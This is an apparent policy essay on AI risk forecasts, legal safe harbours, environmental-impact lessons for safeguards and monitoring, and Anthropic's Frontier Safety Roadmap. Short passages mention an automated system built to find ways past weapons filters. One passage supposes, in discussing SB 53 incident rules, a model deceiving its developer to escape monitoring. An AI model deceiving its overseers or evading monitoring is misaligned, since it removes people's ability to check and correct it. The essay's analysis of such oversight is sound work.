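Private businesses that went public by merging with shell companies set a worse example. The shell company had already raised money on the stock market, and many lawyers thought the safe harbour covered forecasts about the merger. Elizabeth Blankespoor and colleagues (2022) found that only 35 per cent of the businesses with results to check had met or beaten their revenue forecasts. The SEC removed the protection in 2024. These businesses had a strong reason to exaggerate, since a higher forecast could justify a higher price, and AI developers have a similar reason to understate harm.

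### Warnings as evidence in court

Chakravorti reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicted that lawyers would cite the prospectus itself. The four organisations that sued AI developers in November had already quoted Amodei's 25 per cent estimate. In any later filing, Anthropic should report that plaintiffs have used its statements. Writing only that they "may" do so would repeat Facebook's mistake on a small scale.

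Plaintiffs can use a high forecast to show that a developer knew of the danger, and they can call a low one misleading. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million if it loses a lawsuit, and publishing a forecast raises its chance of losing from 10 to 15 per cent. Publishing then adds $10 million to the developer's expected costs, while the benefits go mostly to other people.

Congress faced a similar problem before 2000, when companies feared being sued over statements about whether their computers would handle the new date. A 1998 act limited liability for these statements unless the speaker knew they were false, meant to deceive or was reckless. It also generally prevented plaintiffs from using a labelled "readiness disclosure" to prove that its contents were true. Customers and regulators were demanding the same information, so it is hard to tell how much disclosure the act added.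 The act also had a natural end date, whereas AI developers will keep releasing models.

### A safe harbour for societal forecasts

A safe harbour for AI developers should protect their forecasts but leave them responsible for their products. If a developer met the conditions below, a court could not hold it liable merely because a forecast proved wrong, or treat the published probability alone as proof of carelessness. Injured people could still sue over a dangerous feature or a missing safeguard, and obtain the company's internal data.

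Keeping the forecast out of court altogether, as the 1998 act broadly did, would go too far. If a developer estimated a 30 per cent chance that a feature would contribute to ten deaths and released it without any safeguards, a jury should know about the forecast and could consider it together with what the developer did about the danger.

This would leave some of the $10 million cost in place, so the law should also discourage silence. A developer that published no forecast for a harm on a required list could lose the right to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If that rule raised a silent developer's chance of losing in court to the same 15 per cent, staying silent would no longer save it money.

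To qualify, the developer would have to meet four conditions:

- **A checkable forecast.** It states what will count as the harm, by when and with what probability, and lodges the forecast with an outside body before release.
- **Reasons.** It gives the main evidence for and against its number, including the range of estimates from the staff responsible.
- **Data.** It deposits the evidence with the outside body, which keeps sensitive parts confidential.
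- **Revision.** It reviews the forecast on a fixed date, and within 30 days of learning anything that would change it substantially.

The developer would have to show that it met these conditions, because it holds the documents. A plaintiff could still defeat the protection by proving that the developer did not believe its forecast.

The invented developer that released a more lifelike voice can serve as a test. It forecast a 15 per cent chance that more than 0.2 per cent of weekly users would show signs of emotional reliance within six months.

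| What the developer did | Would the forecast be protected? |
|---|---|
| It met every condition, and the rate reached 0.25 per cent | Yes, because events with a 15 per cent chance sometimes happen |
| Its analysts had estimated 40 per cent, and it left this out | No, because it concealed evidence |
| It learned on 1 April that the rate had jumped to 0.19 per cent, and did not revise the forecast until August | Only until the 30 days ran out on 1 May |
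| It published the number without an explanation | No, because readers could not assess its reasons |

A developer might instead forecast a 95 per cent chance of every harm to avoid being accused of giving too little warning. The safe harbour would do little to protect it, because a warning is no defence for a harmful product and a jury would ask why the company had released something it thought so dangerous. Such forecasts would also score badly whenever the harm did not happen.

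Deliberate ignorance is harder to prevent. A company that never measures emotional reliance has no unfavorable data to conceal. The law could deny protection to a forecast that lacks a current baseline if the developer could have measured one at reasonable cost. Courts would have to decide what cost is reasonable, and some developers would exploit that uncertainty.

The duty to disclose staff estimates might also discourage employees from writing them down. A company could reduce this problem by collecting anonymous estimates from everyone on the relevant team before it chose its official number, and publishing the lowest, median and highest. An employee who privately put the risk at 40 per cent would then have a routine way to record that estimate, and managers would find it harder to claim that nobody had told them.

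Lawyers could also turn the reasons into boilerplate, as they have with risk factors. To avoid rewarding length, judges should check only whether the developer gave reasons, left out important evidence or missed a deadline. A developer that honestly stated a weak argument would keep its protection, and outside reviewers could criticise the argument as soon as it was published.

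## Release decisions, promised safeguards and monitoring

A forecast has no effect if the developer has already decided to release the model. Columbia law professor Michael Gerrard argues that impact statements affect their writers more than their readers. An engineer who has to describe what a road will do to a wetland may move the road before the public sees a draft, and the published statement may show little of the change.

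Gerrard also describes a "near miss" effect, in which designers catch a harmful plan just in time, as with the road through the wetland. In the "tourniquet" effect, the review lasts until a project has lost its money or political support, and its backers give up even though nobody has formally rejected it.

### Whether impact statements change projects

According to Gerrard, *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (1999) found that developers made most changes to their projects before they applied for permission. Between 1990–91 and 1994–96, the share of satisfactory reports rose from 50 to 71 per cent, but the number and significance of changes to projects showed no clear trend. A Danish evaluation found instead that developers changed about half of the projects before applying and more than 90 per cent during the formal process, although most of these later changes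 were minor.

*The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed a dozen mostly European studies of what assessments achieve. In Britain, developers changed their designs in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. They usually made adjustments or added safeguards, and rarely reconsidered something as basic as the location.

Assessments seldom reverse a decision to approve or refuse a project. In one of the British studies, which covered 40 decisions, 35 per cent of planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation, but only one thought the decision would have gone the other way without it. Another 47 per cent thought it had made no difference, and the rest said it had helped in other ways, such as by informing permit conditions. Even the officers who reported an influence may have overstated it,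 because Cashmore and colleagues found signs that people involved in assessments do this.

The figures could also be too low, since they leave out projects that nobody proposed. A company that expects to have to publish the effects of draining a marsh may look for another site from the start. This would support Gerrard's view, but nobody can count how often it happens.

Writing a system card could affect AI developers in the same way. Staff who test a model for the card may find a fault and fix it weeks before release. Outsiders could judge how often this happens if each card listed the changes the company made because of its assessment. If a company's cards listed no changes for ten releases in a row, that would suggest it was assessing models too late to change them.

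### Comparing a release with its alternatives

The 1978 regulations called the comparison of alternatives "the heart of the environmental impact statement". The comparison included taking no action, so readers could see what the project would add to changes that would happen anyway. In its record of decision, the agency had to state whether it had adopted all practicable means of reducing the harm and, if not, why not. Since 2023 the statute has also required agencies to analyse the environmental damage that not acting could cause, such as continued pollution from an old power station that a new one would replace.

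Canadian practice distinguishes alternatives to a project from other ways of carrying it out. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency had to consider both when it assessed the Mount Milligan gold and copper mine. For the invented developer that wants to give its chatbot a lifelike voice, keeping the chatbot text-only is an alternative to the project, and ending voice conversations after an hour is another way of carrying it out.

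Agencies can weaken the comparison of alternatives by defining a project's purpose so narrowly that only their preferred option qualifies. When the Army Corps of Engineers considered how to supply water to Marion, Illinois, and a neighbouring water district in the 1990s, it examined only single sources that could serve both, which favoured a new reservoir. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that the Corps should have considered supplying them separately. An AI developer could make the same mistake by defining its purpose as "releasing a voice feature in March".

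System cards usually describe the model a company has chosen to release and its chosen safeguards. They do not normally estimate what would happen if the company delayed the model, limited access to it or removed a feature, and SB 53 does not require such a comparison. The invented developer could publish one in a few lines. It put the chance of passing its threshold for emotional reliance at 15 per cent with the voice, and at 6 per cent with both the voice and the one-hour limit. Suppose it also estimated a 4 per cent chance without the voice, because some users already rely on the text version. The voice would then add 11 percentage points to the risk, and the limit would remove nine of them.

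Limiting access reduces total harm even if the risk to each user stays the same. If 0.25 per cent of people who have the voice show signs of reliance, a release to all 100 million users would affect 250,000 people, while a release to 5 million would affect 12,500. The developer could then improve the feature before offering it to everyone else. A delay is useful only if the developer uses the time, so a developer considering a three-month delay should name the test or repair it would finish.

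The case for releasing a risky model often depends on what rivals would do. In February 2026 Anthropic removed language from its safety policy that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. As GovAI explains, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. This is a claim about the no-action alternative, which a developer could quantify. Suppose a company withholds a feature, and a rival offers a version that is twice as harmful per person. If 40 per cent of the feature's users switch to the rival, withholding it reduces total harm by a fifth. If 60 per cent switch, total harm rises by a fifth. A company that relies on this argument should publish its estimate of the share who would switch and its evidence that the rival's product is worse.

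### Promised safeguards that avoid a full statement

Agencies write the shorter environmental assessments for projects such as a small visitor centre or a larger car park, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). If an assessment finds a significant effect, the agency can sometimes still avoid a full impact statement by promising safeguards that would make the effect insignificant. This outcome, called a mitigated finding of no significant impact, saves time and can produce a better project, but the finding is sound only if the agency carries out the safeguards and they work.

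The Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) told agencies to publish these promises, state them as measurable standards and set up a way to ensure they were kept. It also explained that if a safeguard is missing or works less well than predicted, the basis for the finding is in doubt. Yet the guidance was not binding and did not require an agency to restart its review. It suggested further analysis only if the agency still had a decision to make about the project.

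The Council had reason to be concerned about promised safeguards. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) notes that agencies often used them to avoid full statements, did not always carry them out, and sometimes neither checked whether the safeguards worked nor published the results. The Supreme Court had also held in *Robertson*, the 1989 case about a ski resort and worst-case analysis, that NEPA requires agencies to discuss safeguards but not to adopt a complete plan for them.

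Some agencies have stricter rules of their own. *Mitigation Under NEPA* (Fristik, 2012) compares the US Army with the rural development agency of the Department of Agriculture, Fristik's own department. Both put safeguards into binding agreements, but the Army's rule also treats a safeguard as non-existent until somebody has budgeted the money and assigned the staff. NASA's *Mitigation and monitoring* rule, still in force in September 2026, requires the agency or the project's sponsor to carry out the safeguards on which a finding depends.

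Evidence on whether developers keep such promises is patchy. In Culhane's American audit, promises to reduce harm matched the results more closely than other forecasts did. English housebuilders did much worse. Between June and August 2024, researchers visited 42 new estates to look for the bird boxes, trees and meadows that housebuilders had promised in return for planning permission. Only 53 per cent of the promised features were there, according to the University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife*. The full results are in *Lost Nature* (2024), published by Wild Justice, a campaign group with an interest in the subject, but anyone can easily confirm that a bird box is missing. The promises were legally binding, so binding language alone was not enough to ensure that housebuilders kept them.

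Safeguards can also fail after they are put in place. Swenson (2012) reports in *Environmental Impact Statements in the Mining Industry* that safeguards failed to prevent pollution at 16 of the 25 American mines where researchers compared predicted and actual water quality. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* that failed safeguards were the most common cause of damage to water. They had great difficulty obtaining the records, some of which existed only as disorganised paper files.

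AI developers make similar decisions when they release a dangerous model because its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. In its list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) writes that its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It protects these models with filters, access controls and other measures, and promises to keep the protection at least as rigorous as it is now. But it cannot promise "a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the filters are running and how many attacks they stop. Anthropic has disclosed that its weapons filters were off for some contractors for eleven months, so even whether the filters are running needs to be checked.

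### Monitoring in California and Canada

California's environmental law has addressed this weakness since 1989. An agency that approves a project on condition of certain safeguards must make them enforceable through permits, contracts or similar means, and must adopt a monitoring or reporting programme that ensures the developer carries them out. For example, if a builder must plant 500 oaks to replace a wood, an inspector can count the trees.

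Canada's follow-up programmes have a broader purpose, which federal law defines as checking whether an assessment was accurate and whether the safeguards worked. A Canadian inspector would therefore also need to know whether birds had returned to the new oaks, and whether the assessment had correctly predicted how many would leave the old wood. This is closer to what is needed for AI, since a chatbot's safeguard may run exactly as promised and still not help anyone. It also costs more, and a 1993 review of Canadian metal mines found that regional staff lacked the resources to ensure that protective measures were carried out and achieved their aims.

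### A monitoring loop for a model

A developer can connect its forecast to what it does later by deciding before release what it will measure and how it will respond to the results. For the hypothetical chatbot, this plan could be short.

| Part of the loop | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Forecast | A 15 per cent chance that more than 0.2 per cent of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance in any month within six months |
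| Data source | A university's monthly check of a million randomly chosen users |
| Threshold for action | A monthly rate of 0.18 per cent |
| Response | A one-hour limit on voice conversations for all users within 14 days |
| Published correction | A new forecast within 30 days, with an explanation of the error in the old one |

The threshold for action is lower than the one in the forecast so that the developer can act before the harm reaches that higher level. If the rate starts at 0.15 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points a month, it reaches the action threshold of 0.18 per cent after three months and the forecast threshold of 0.2 per cent after five, which leaves two months for the limit to work.

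The developer should choose its response before release, when it does not yet know how much revenue a limit would cost. It should also have a stronger measure ready in case the limit fails, such as withdrawing the voice. The Council on Environmental Quality similarly advised agencies to assess several safeguards in advance, so that they would have another to use if one failed.

The correction should cover the reasoning as well as the number. Suppose the developer assumed that people would get bored with the voice after a month, but people used it more each week. Raising the forecast from 15 to 60 per cent would warn readers about this feature, and admitting the mistaken assumption would also improve the forecast for the next feature. If the one-hour limit proved useless, the developer could not count on it again when estimating the risk of another release.

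### Which data exist now

Developers' studies of how people use their models come closest to a regular data source. In 2025, economists at OpenAI and Harvard used automated classifiers to sort more than a million ChatGPT conversations by purpose and found that nearly three-quarters of messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic has published similar figures on the occupational tasks people use Claude for. These studies can show that translators use a model more each month, but not whether their clients have stopped paying them. OpenAI's study also left out business accounts, where many of the effects on jobs would begin.

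Incident reports cover rarer and more serious events. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to qualify in another way, for example if a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential. From January 2027 the office will produce an anonymized yearly summary, which may show how many incidents occurred but not which company's forecast was wrong.

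European rules cover more kinds of harm. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a single death or case of serious harm to health can qualify. Under the Code of Practice, the first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. But the developer has to connect the harm to its model, which is much easier for a cyberattack than for a teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends. The public does not normally see these reports either.

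Public databases fill part of the gap. Since 2020 the AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm, mostly from the news, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Both help find harms that a developer did not forecast. They are poor at measuring how common a harm is, because many victims never speak to a journalist and the databases do not record how many people used each system safely. If the number of reports doubled while the number of users tripled, the rate per user would fall by a third, but a reader who saw only the reports would think the problem was getting worse.

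None of these sources would show whether the forecast about emotional reliance was correct. For gradual harms, a developer has to arrange its own measurements and let outsiders check them.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, most with target dates, that Anthropic introduced when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The company describes it as a "forcing function" that helps many departments work towards the same goals. Anthropic keeps a log of changes and an archive of old goals in their original wording, so readers can compare each grade with what was promised. The table draws on that archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

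| Goal | Final target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Complete by 2 April |
| Write a report on policies for keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Complete on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Complete as of 8 July |
| Finish the first stage of two security projects | 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved" |
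| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution, a statement of the values Anthropic wants its models to have | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on 19 October |
| Build an automated system that finds ways past the weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Complete on 6 October |

The record looks good, but Anthropic graded itself generously on some goals. One security project was meant to simulate extreme precautions, including physical ones. Anthropic moved the deadline for its first stage from May to September and later reported that it had not focused on the physical controls, but still marked the project complete. Under the constitution goal, Anthropic tested its arguments about its models' values less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data, because the check had found nothing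 that its existing reviews missed. Dropping the check was sensible, but an outside grader would probably have called the goal partly met instead of retiring it.

The stated confidence levels cannot be scored without percentages. If "moderate" had meant 70 per cent, completing the automated system would have given a Brier loss of 0.09. Scores over several years would show how well Anthropic judged what it could achieve. Adding a percentage to each goal would take very little work.

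Even perfect scores would show only that Anthropic can predict and complete its own work. For example, Anthropic compared its automated system with outside participants who had been offered rewards for defeating the filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of filters, and it took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic passed its own test, but the result does not show how likely a real attacker is to get dangerous instructions. It also suggests that an attacker with similar automation could work much faster than a human. Anthropic could use the system to make a more informative prediction, such as an 80 per cent chance that its next filters will resist the system for 48 hours on at least six of the eight questions.

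Outside graders have also mostly judged AI companies on their policies and practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety frameworks against standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 per cent, and a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and outside testers. A company could score well on either scale and still badly misjudge how much harm its models will do.

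Critics of the Roadmap object mainly to the policy rewrite it accompanied, which turned several of Anthropic's earlier promises, including protection against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. The Roadmap's own goals are explicitly not hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. GovAI's researchers worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

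Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. GovAI's researchers describe one such distortion. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had passed a danger threshold, because passing it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The researchers came to view the change more favourably than they had at first, because they thought an honest account of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep.

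This defence is stronger for tasks than for conditions on release. Anthropic should be free to abandon a check that finds nothing, and readers can see from the log that it did. A condition on release matters most when it has become hard to meet, which is also when a company most wants to change it. The timing of Anthropic's goals makes this a practical concern. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but the target date for its broadest set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. It could commit now to publishing a list of the improvements that are still unfinished, and how much risk each one leaves, before it uses such a model at scale.
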